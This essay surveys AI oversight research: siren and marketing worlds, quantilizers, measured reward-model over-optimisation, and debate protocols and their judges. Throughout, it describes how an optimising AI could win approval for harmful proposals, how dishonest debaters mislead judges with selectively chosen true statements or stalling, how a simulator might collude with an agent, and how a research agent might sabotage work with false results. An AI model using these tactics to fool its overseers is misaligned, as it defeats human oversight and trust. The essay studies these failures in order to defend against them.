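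A reader suggested taking the first acceptable world the search finds, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than choosing the best of a limited pool. In the table, the best of 100,000 candidates is ten times as likely to be a siren as the first acceptable one, but the judge gets the best of about ten acceptable worlds instead of a typical one.

Both methods assume that, of the candidates the judge sees and approves, far more are good than bad. This might hold for random draws from a suitable collection of worlds, but it would not hold for proposals from an AI that wants her approval, because the AI could submit a siren world first and she would accept it.

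A third possibility, which Armstrong suggests, is to limit the search to realistic options. He observes that a thousand random worlds are very unlikely to include a siren or marketing world, but they are also unlikely to include anything worth having. He guesses that finding a good world would take at least a trillion. Suppose instead that humanity faces 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to support a particular charity or buy a particular stock. These give 2²⁵ possible futures, or about 33.5 million. Because people chose the decisions for their importance, these futures are much more likely to include a good one than the same number of random worlds.

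The small number of futures provides only part of the protection. If sirens were as common among them as in the example above, the top-ranked future would still be a siren about one time in 30. The method relies mostly on the futures being ordinary consequences of ordinary choices, which nobody has optimised to impress the judge. Armstrong also imagines using the 25 decisions to choose which of 25 AIs to switch on, provided that none of them optimises for the inspection criteria. An AI that did would be active in half of the 33.5 million futures and could turn each of those into a marketing world.

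### Whether a lower bar helps

Several readers found it odd that asking for less should produce a better world. One of them described two functions over possible worlds, one for how much people would truly prefer each world and one for how well it scores on the criteria. The two functions peak at different worlds, but the world that scores highest on the criteria need not be one that people would like least. If the criteria are the best available estimate of what people want, the highest-scoring world is still the best bet, even if it is predictably a marketing world. Another reader argued that lowering the bar on the things the judge measures lets in worlds that score worse on them, but does nothing to make those worlds better in the respects the criteria leave out.

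Armstrong agreed and said this was why he had given separate reasons to expect marketing worlds to be bad. A world that scores as high as possible will probably divert effort and energy away from what people really want. If they want apples and the criteria count bananas, the world with the most bananas is likely to have no apples.

The fruit example assumes that bananas and apples compete for the same land and that counting one gives no information about the other. A judge's approval is usually more closely related to value. When value and error are independent and normal, the readers are right. Candidates with an approval of at least 2 are worth about 1.3 on average, while the candidate with the highest approval out of a million is worth about 3.4 on average, so a judge who accepts any candidate scoring at least 2 loses more than half of the value. When errors are heavy-tailed, Armstrong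 is right that a moderate score is the better sign. The disagreement is therefore about how the judge's errors behave at the extremes, which she cannot learn from ordinary cases.

One of the critics also looked for a hidden assumption that would rescue Armstrong's conclusion and found a good one. People who imagine a random acceptable world may be thinking of a plausible one. Worlds that people would work to bring about are more likely to happen than worlds nobody wants, so choosing among plausible worlds brings in human preferences that the criteria leave out. On this reading, satisficing is safer because of where the candidates come from, and lowering the threshold helps because it makes the choice depend more on that source and less on the score.

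Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, develop a similar idea formally. In their example, a robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that tries to maximise a random function of its camera images would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold that lies between the two robots' levels. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount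 avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

This helps to answer the readers, who compared the highest-scoring world with a random one. Marklund and colleagues compare that world with what would happen if nobody optimised anything, which is a much higher standard. They have in mind settings where almost all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing and present arrangements are worth far more. That is plausible for the whole future of a civilisation, but not for a shortlist of bus routes, since none of the options would destroy the city.

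### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, a more exact way of optimising only moderately. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution that its designers trust, such as the plans human planners might draw up. It ranks these plans by score, discards all but the top fraction q, and picks one of the rest at random.

The designers do not need to know which plans are bad. They only need to know that a plan from the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of at most c. The quantilizer makes each surviving plan 1/q times as likely as it was before, and no plan becomes more likely than that. The expected cost of its choice is therefore at most

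c / q

which it reaches only if the surviving plans carry all of the cost.

Suppose that ordinary transit designs have hidden costs of £1 million on average. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of designs has an expected hidden cost of at most £10 million, and one that picks from the top hundredth has an expected hidden cost of at most £100 million. Similarly, the best of n random designs has an expected hidden cost of at most £n million. If the judge instead searches for the best possible design, neither rule limits the expected hidden cost.

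Choosing at random among the acceptable candidates in the siren example is quantilizing with q = 1/10,000. The bound on the chance of choosing a siren is one in 100,000, and the actual chance equals the bound because every siren is in the top group. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the judge would have to raise q to 1/1,000, and nine tenths of the candidates in her top group would then be unacceptable.

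Demski and Garrabrant point out several weaknesses in quantilizers. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to estimate its expected harm. Lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve the method if it improves itself or builds another agent. The bound applies to a single choice, so a thousand choices can add up to a thousand times the harm.

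The base distribution matters most for oversight by explanation. A judge can examine how human planners' past designs turned out, and few planners could construct a siren world if they tried. An AI that can produce a better design than any planner is useful because its designs are unlike theirs, but for the same reason, the planners' record provides little evidence about the hidden costs of the AI's designs.

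### Measured over-optimisation

Developers already select for approval when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model to predict people's ratings. They can also select for approval without changing the chatbot by using best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this goes too far. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

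The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

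Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because the expected gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar curve fits methods that train the chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, so the problem is not specific to one training method.

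Heavy-tailed errors could in principle explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of sequences with the models and ran an adversarial search for text that one of them overrated. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and the search found only small gains. They concluded that the decline probably comes from errors that are not independent of value, because the features that most inflate the proxy's score also make the answer worse. They could not rule out heavy tails in parts of the space they didn't search, or in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

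More feedback makes over-optimisation less severe, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched among up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection achieved. Their theory predicts that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

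√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the search is allowed to use.

More search helps until K reaches log M. Beyond that point, the judge's feedback doesn't contain enough information to guide the search. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 to ten quadrillion. The measured peaks fitted the √log M curve very closely and ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but the predicted form fitted better in tests on the larger ones.

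Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which their experiment defines as the truth. A developer who has only human ratings cannot see where the peak is. She can collect new ratings as the search continues, as Gao and colleagues recommend, but she learns only whether people still approve of the answers, not whether the answers are still good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second source of over-optimisation. It also leaves out adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

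## What debate assumes about lies and about judges

A judge who inspects a siren world alone is outmatched, because the builder knows what she will check. Debate gives her a second AI, as capable as the builder, that is rewarded for exposing what the builder has hidden. Suppose the builder, Alice, proposes a future in which one town in a million is a prison camp. The judge would almost certainly miss the camps in five hundred random visits, but Bob, the second AI, has studied the whole design and can send her straight to one.

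This hope depends on two assumptions. One is the central claim of the original debate proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For a siren world, this means Bob can always make a true accusation that leads to something the judge can check. Some flaws are too subtle for her to find but obvious once someone points them out. Others stay hard to judge even then, because the accusation may itself have flaws that a further reply has to expose.

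Debate also assumes that the judge can tell a good refutation from a bad one. Bob is rewarded for winning, so he has as much reason to invent a prison camp in a good world as to report one in a bad world.

### Hellworlds that nobody can explain

Bob's accusation will fail if no human could understand the harm. Armstrong considered this possibility in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). He uses "hellworld" to mean a world of very low value by human standards, perhaps one with many tortured simulated minds. It might still look irresistibly good to anyone who didn't examine it closely.

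Armstrong thinks some hellworlds must be indescribable. A person can take in only a finite set of descriptions, and the set is much smaller if they must not fundamentally change her values. There is no reason to suspect that every world outside those limits is good, and a powerful AI that wanted to build a hellworld could put the hellish parts there. When a reader asked why the second set should be much smaller, the answer was to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without one's values changing.

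Armstrong then argues that a trustworthy AI could give a more informative summary of the problem than the trivial "it's an indescribable hellworld". Human values are vague and changeable, so calling a world a hellworld presupposes some procedure for working out what they are, such as combining a person's conflicting preferences into a consistent whole. The AI could name the value that the world violates and say which part of the procedure produced it. Armstrong doubts that the world would violate human values at all if the AI could not do this, because those values come from us.

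A description lets the judge see for herself what is wrong, while a summary tells her what kind of wrong it is and why it is wrong by her own standards. A chemist can give a farmer such a summary by warning her that a pesticide damages nerves, without teaching her the chemistry.

If every hellworld can be described, Bob always has a winning move in principle, although he may be unable to find it. If some can only be summarised, he is in a much weaker position. Armstrong assumes a trustworthy summariser, but Bob is a competitor who could call any proposal an indescribable hellworld. The judge should believe him only if he can break his summary into claims that she can test. Armstrong accepts that his approach depends mostly on trustworthiness. He thinks people could avoid hellworlds with the help of a trustworthy AI that debates or plays devil's advocate, but that anyone able to build one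 has probably already solved the problem of making AI friendly. If some hellworlds cannot even be summarised, neither debate nor any other method based on giving reasons will detect them.

Commenters on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* looked for examples. One said he knew that some works of art were bad but could not explain why in formal language. This may not be much of a problem for debate, because he recognises bad art when he sees it, and Bob could show it to him. The same commenter imagined a world that looks almost exactly like ours, except that animals, and people who cannot speak, feel pain infinitely worse than anything known on Earth. Armstrong replied that the commenter had just described it. But a judge who had heard the description still could not tell whether the world in front of her was like that. Bob therefore has to demonstrate the harm as well as describe it,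 and when the harm is in another creature's experience, he may have nothing to show her.

Some people answer Armstrong that an indescribable hellworld could not be very hellish, because a preference that can never influence a person's choices must be weak. This is plausible if the person is unsure what she values, but if she is instead unsure of the facts, she may care intensely about torture and still not know that it is happening.

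### Whether checking is easier than producing

Even if Bob can demonstrate the harm, he saves the judge work only if she can check his accusation more easily than she could find the harm herself. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will struggle to find the subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

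Many people hold the more general view that checking work is easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but is quick to test. But some properties of a website are harder to check than others. A visitor can see at once whether it loads her photographs, but not whether it leaks her data.

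John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that this intuition comes from a biased sample. People often associate it with the conjecture that P and NP are different, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture has little bearing on problems where checking is hard. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will halt.

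A defender of the asymmetry compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches high. It is hard to tell whether a pile exceeds six inches by a millionth of an inch, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a judge who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. Others pointed out that the producer can supply a proof. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a number is the product of two primes is hard unless whoever multiplied them also provides the factors.

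Wentworth was not reassured, because an adversary will look for work that seems clear to the judge but is wrong. He also thought that everyday examples make checking look easier than it is. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, he argued, only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing a mistake were punishable by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. His opponent replied that if making a mistake were punishable by death, nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

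Whether a meaningful chance of catching a lie is enough depends on how the judge's verdict is used. Suppose she catches one lie in five. In training, a debater will lose more than it gains by lying, on average, if the penalty for a detected lie is more than four times the reward for an undetected one. But if she is deciding whether to approve irreversible plans, she will approve four out of five bad ones.

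Debate also changes what the judge has to check. A plan w is safe if it contains no harm h:

safe(w) ⇔ ∀h ¬harm(w, h)

To confirm this herself, she would have to consider every possible harm. Bob only needs to name one, and she can then check for it. Software security is similar. A defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place, but whoever finds it can prove it exists by breaking into the system.

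Wentworth's opponent therefore asked for a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it. He had looked at entries to a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth answered that people would usually fail to notice real counterexamples. He also cited juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases. Another participant objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons. The evidence from software favours debate, but software is an unusually good case because anyone can test a claimed vulnerability by running the attack, and Bob has no similar way to prove that a plan will go wrong in thirty years.

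The same disagreement arises over whether people could safely use AI to do alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, argues that humans could not verify an AI's proposal for a "pivotal act", a single action meant to end the danger from unaligned AI. In his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because verification is much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Some of the most important questions will therefore depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, with little feedback from practice. Most research and development gets that feedback, so its record is weaker evidence about those questions.

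In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes a stronger claim than the slogan, that verifying solutions is generally easy. If Wentworth agreed, he would think it made sense to delegate alignment work to AI. But he suspects that even everyday products such as keyboards and refrigerators have flaws that buyers don't notice. One reply was that such flaws matter to the argument only if designing a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing what is wrong with an existing one. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to delegate a task, but a judge deciding whether to approve a future has to be able to check it successfully, however hard it would have been to design it herself.

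In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how easy they are to evaluate. He thinks the easiest is research where success means raising a number. Normal science is harder, but people have a good record of evaluating it because they can run experiments. With conceptual research, people can often only think about it, which he considers a comparatively weak test. Christiano's appeal to experience fits the first two kinds better than the third, and a proposal for the whole future is closer to conceptual research than to an experiment. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first automate empirical research, including tests of oversight methods, and that this will help people evaluate the rest.

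Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who cannot check a string theory textbook may still trust it because she knows how professors write textbooks. Researchers assessing a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get things right, but they may not have the same evidence about an AI. Debate depends on both kinds of evaluation. The judge examines the arguments, but Bob's failure to find a harm is reassuring only if his training has made him good at finding harms and willing to report them.

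### Errors that do not average out

Even if Bob finds the harm and explains it clearly, the judge may still decide against him. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has a "defeater", a counterargument that exposes it. He points out that every argument, including the honest ones, may have a pseudo-defeater that initially convinces the judge. Honest play is still an equilibrium in that case, because a debater gains nothing by abandoning it alone, but there may also be dishonest equilibria.

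How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they are random or systematic. If 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on every question, and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they instead share a bias that makes them all wrong about the same 40 per cent of questions, their majority verdict will be wrong about those questions too, and adding more judges with the same bias will not help.

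The same is true in training. Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty random ones, because the random labels average about two per digit and the correct digit gets one more. But if most labellers mistook a crossed seven for a four, the network would learn their mistake. Yudkowsky emphasises that human raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a capable system can learn them too.

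Optimisation makes systematic errors more harmful by steering work towards them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that mistakes in AI-generated research will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They may also be unlike the mistakes people make, in which case experience with human colleagues does little to prepare reviewers. AI systems that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, so agreement among ten systems may be little better evidence than the judgement of one. According to the paper, debate may fail partly because it has no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

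### The debate safety case

The most detailed account of what debate needs from its judges is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from UK AISI. In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where it is going to be used. Here, the system is an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The sketch has four key claims:

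1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. When the debaters play this well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps its error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

To support the claim that good play leads to few mistakes, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each path. Debate is meant to reach nearly the same answers with a fraction of the work. But the imaginary process reaches correct answers only if its judges do, so the sketch assumes "good human input", meaning judgments that reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.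 Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, but developers would have to show that systematic errors are small, both in the human judges and in the model that simulates them. The simulator might also misrepresent human judgment deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent, so developers would need evidence that it is incapable of doing so.

Trial debates could provide some of the evidence about human judges. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but a judge who does well there may do badly elsewhere. In subjects without known answers, they can look for familiar biases but may miss undiscovered ones. Researchers also don't know how small the systematic error has to be. *Can we trust the judge?* suggests training debaters against models of human cognitive biases and analysing verdicts with signal detection theory, which has separate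 measures for how well a judge tells true claims from false ones and how readily she calls claims true in general. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they do not think anyone could currently turn their sketch into a strong argument for safety.

They also propose that the company use a finished research paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate had an independent one in ten chance of missing a flaw, five debates would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But five debates are no better than one if the flaw exploits a bias that affects the judge every time.

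The sketch does not try to cover siren worlds. It excludes questions that involve value judgments, where Buhl and colleagues expect human bias to be worse. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much damage as this setting allows, and argue that a few such errors would still be tolerable. For this to hold, ρk must be small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions between rounds of training. When the judge approves an entire future, a single decision puts everything at stake, so later training cannot meet this condition.

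### Tolerating errors in unknown places

Nobody can list all of a judge's systematic errors in advance. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from Irving's team at UK AISI, therefore looks for a form of debate that works wherever the errors are, as long as there are not too many. It assumes that

Pr(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε

for questions x drawn from some distribution μ. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of this distribution. Whenever the debate reaches a question in his set, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives even if the judge is wrong about everything in the set. The judge's real errors also fit into a set of this size, so such an argument should survive them too.

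Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so the post suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Researchers could test the copy on questions drawn from μ to check that it does not reject too many. The drawback is that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance.

Choosing μ is a more serious difficulty. It could represent the questions people normally encounter or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge. Suppose people normally encounter a million equally common questions and the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of them. Debaters who learn which 10,000 she gets wrong could steer every debate towards those, and her 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary questions would not protect against this. If μ instead represents the debaters' questions, researchers can learn what those are by watching debates, but they would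 then have to assume that the judge is nearly always right about questions that may be very strange.

A commenter doubted that Alice could win many debates under this rule. If she claims that a particular program halts, Bob can put every question relevant to that program in his set, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. The same could happen to a proposal for a particular future, and then the rule would reject siren worlds along with almost every other proposal.

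The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One suggestion was to compare the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This finds the most error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but gives no evidence about how often the judge is wrong.

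## Misleading a judge with true statements

A judge who understands every statement can still reach the wrong verdict, because someone else chooses which statements she hears. A rule against lying does not prevent this. For example, Alice can describe a transit design using only true statements and leave out the fact that one district would lose its only bus.

### Pixels chosen by opponents

Irving and colleagues included a very simple debate of this kind in their 2018 paper, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, picked at random. Two debaters saw the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns showing the judge one bright pixel at a time. Neither could misreport a pixel, so all the evidence was true, but the liar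 could pick pixels that made a five look like an eight.

A search program played both sides, trying thousands of continuations before each move and checking how the judge would respond. In one version, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. In the other, both debaters named their digits in advance and the judge chose between those two. Here the program tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the honest debater lost if any of them fooled the judge.

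| Who chose the pixels | Digits the judge chose between | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | All ten | 48.2 per cent | 59.4 per cent |
| The debaters | All ten | 59.7 per cent | 74.4 per cent |
| The debaters | The two they named | 85.2 per cent | 88.9 per cent |

Part of the rise from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent that Irving and colleagues emphasise comes from giving the judge two options instead of ten. The results with all ten digits are a fairer test of how much the choice of pixels matters. In those results, accuracy still rose by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six, even though a liar chose half of them.

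When both debaters had named their digits, the liar still fooled the judge on about 11 per cent of images when six pixels were revealed and 15 per cent when four were, without showing a false pixel. Most of its wins involved eights and nines, as when it passed off a four as a nine. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this. To prove that a five is not an eight, the honest debater would have to show a dark gap where the eight has a stroke, but the rules allowed it to show only bright pixels.

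The judge was also weak because it had been trained on random pixels, so it treated the liar's carefully chosen ones as if they were random too. A judge who knew how they had been selected could discount them.

### A judge who knows how the evidence was designed

Knowing how the evidence was selected does not fully protect a judge either. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the full results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

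If he investigated nothing, she would always acquit. If he established the truth in every case, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant, clears an innocent one with probability 4/7, and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. After an incriminating result, Bayes' rule gives

P(guilty | incriminating) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

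The judge is now indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so she convicts 60.

The judge makes no error of reasoning. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to 30 per cent, and they do, because she is 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40. The prosecutor gains because she convicts once she is 50 per cent sure. He loses no convictions by lowering her suspicion of the 40 defendants she acquits, since she would have acquitted them anyway. Lowering it lets him raise her suspicion of the other 60 to the threshold while the average stays at 30 per cent.

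The investigation does not make her verdicts any more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about all 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones, which is again 70, but she sends the other 30 innocent defendants to prison.

An AI system that chose which tests to run on its own proposal would be in the prosecutor's position, even if it reported every result honestly. The judge in the example has to accept whatever investigation she is given, but a real supervisor could demand different tests if she knew which ones to ask for.

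### When interested parties reveal everything

Competition might solve this problem, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied parties who can withhold information but whose statements the decision-maker can verify. They found that competition may be unnecessary if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, though it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

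A sophisticated judge needs no competition because she can treat silence as bad news. Suppose a planner can prove what his design will cost but says nothing. If the judge assumes the highest possible cost, any planner with a cheaper design will want to reveal the figure. Only the planner with the most expensive design gains nothing by speaking, and the judge has already guessed his cost correctly. This works only if she knows that he has the figure and wants approval.

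Treating silence as suspicious would not help the judge against this prosecutor, who reports everything he finds but has arranged not to find out too much. An opponent who could order further tests would help. Suppose that after each incriminating result, the defence may add a test that exposes a tenth of the guilty and never implicates anyone innocent. The test exposes three of the 60 incriminated defendants. Of the remaining 57, 27 are guilty, or about 47 per cent, so the judge acquits them all and convictions fall from 60 to three. A prosecutor who expects this should establish the truth in every case, because no further test can then take away his 30 correct convictions.

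The two sides in an AI debate have opposed interests, as required, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. But both sides in a real debate have a limited number of turns, while the defence in this example can always order another test and the judge has time to consider the result.

### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey studied such limits in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, using a model they call feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is the value of some quantity f that depends on them. Two debaters who know the whole world each give an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise them. The judge knows the prior probability of each possible world, and her final estimate is the expected value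 of f given the features she has seen. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

Debate works if f depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone, so neither gains by giving a false answer. If f depends on even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Conjunctions are especially hard to debate. Suppose a plan is safe only if all twenty of its components work. Each has a 50% chance of working, and in fact they all do. Each debater can reveal ten features. Alice, arguing that the plan is safe, reveals ten working components. Bob reveals only irrelevant features, such as the colour of the buses. The judge now puts the probability that the other ten components all work at 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and decides for Bob. Two debaters who cared only about winning would both have given that probability as their answer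 from the start, even though the plan is certainly safe.

A more suspicious judge would ask why Bob never mentioned a broken component. He would have shown her one if it existed, so his silence is strong evidence that the plan is safe. The judge in the model cannot infer this because she ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing which features to reveal. Kovařík and Carey's result on conjunctions therefore applies less to a judge who reasons about silence, as judges are expected to do in the original case for debate.

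On other questions, the judge stays uncertain or repeatedly changes her mind. Suppose she has to say whether an odd number of components are faulty. If each component is equally likely to be faulty or sound, she has no reason to favour either answer until she has seen every one. If faults are rare, she will assume that the unseen components are sound. She will then be confident after each fault is revealed, but the next fault will reverse her answer, so whoever speaks last can win.

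A dishonest debater can also stall. Bob might truthfully point out that a bridge on the route cannot carry buses, and Alice must then use a turn to show that the city has already paid for a stronger one. If each of his objections takes her three turns to answer, he can use up the debate before she makes her own case.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the outcome changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If reversing the order moves the judge's final belief by 0.4, optimal debaters could give an answer that is wrong by at least 0.2. A large difference is therefore a warning, but a small one does little to show that the verdict is right. In the example with twenty components, the verdict is wrong even though the order makes no difference.

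Debate is more predictable when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. The judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds she gives to a claim, then change by a fixed amount with each argument:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + Alice's N strongest arguments − Bob's N strongest arguments

The order of the arguments no longer matters, and any error comes from those Alice and Bob had no time to use. Suppose the odds are even at first. Alice has three arguments that each multiply the odds in her favour by 4, and Bob has twenty that each multiply the odds against her by 1.5. After three rounds, the judge favours Alice by 19 to 1. If the judge had heard all the arguments, she would have favoured Bob by 52 to 1.

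The judge can detect this danger if the debaters present their strongest arguments first and she knows roughly how many remain. None of Bob's remaining arguments can be stronger than the one he just made, but seventeen of them could still multiply the odds against Alice by up to 1.5¹⁷, or about 985. That is more than enough to reverse the verdict, so the judge should keep listening.

### Rules against evasion, ambiguity and misleading implications

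Debaters who use ordinary language have more ways to mislead than the debaters in the model, who can only point to features. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI found several of these ways when people debated physics puzzles, and changed the rules in response. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes their work in late 2019, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) lists the problems and the remedies they adopted.

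In free-form debates, the dishonest side could avoid the weak part of its case. When the honest debater asked whether a result would still hold for an iceberg of uneven density, the opponent claimed not to understand and asked a new question. The judge found it hard to keep track of which objections had been answered.

The team therefore divided debates into structured rounds. Both debaters make a few short claims at the same time, then object to each other's claims. A debater must either concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the whole subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This prevents a debater from changing the subject, and leaves the judge with one narrow disagreement instead of two long speeches. Barnes and colleagues had also noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and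 then made individually true claims within that framework. Because both sides have to make a positive case in the new format, the honest debater can offer her own way of approaching the problem.

Structured rounds created a new problem, because a debater could mislead the judge with claims that were all true. Suppose Alice argues that a new tram line will take cars off the road. She says that it will carry 40,000 passengers a day, is within budget, and was popular with passengers during a trial. All three claims are true, but 38,000 of those passengers already travel by bus. Bob has to choose one claim to attack, and none of them is false.

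Meta-debate lets Bob challenge what Alice's claims imply, because each round includes the question of which answer its claims support. Bob can concede all three claims and argue that they do not show that anyone will stop driving. The judge also decides which of two answers is better, rather than whether a statement is true, so Bob does not have to prove that Alice said anything false. The judge still has to recognise that the implication is misleading. Kovařík and Carey warn that whether someone is arguing fairly may be harder to judge than the original question.

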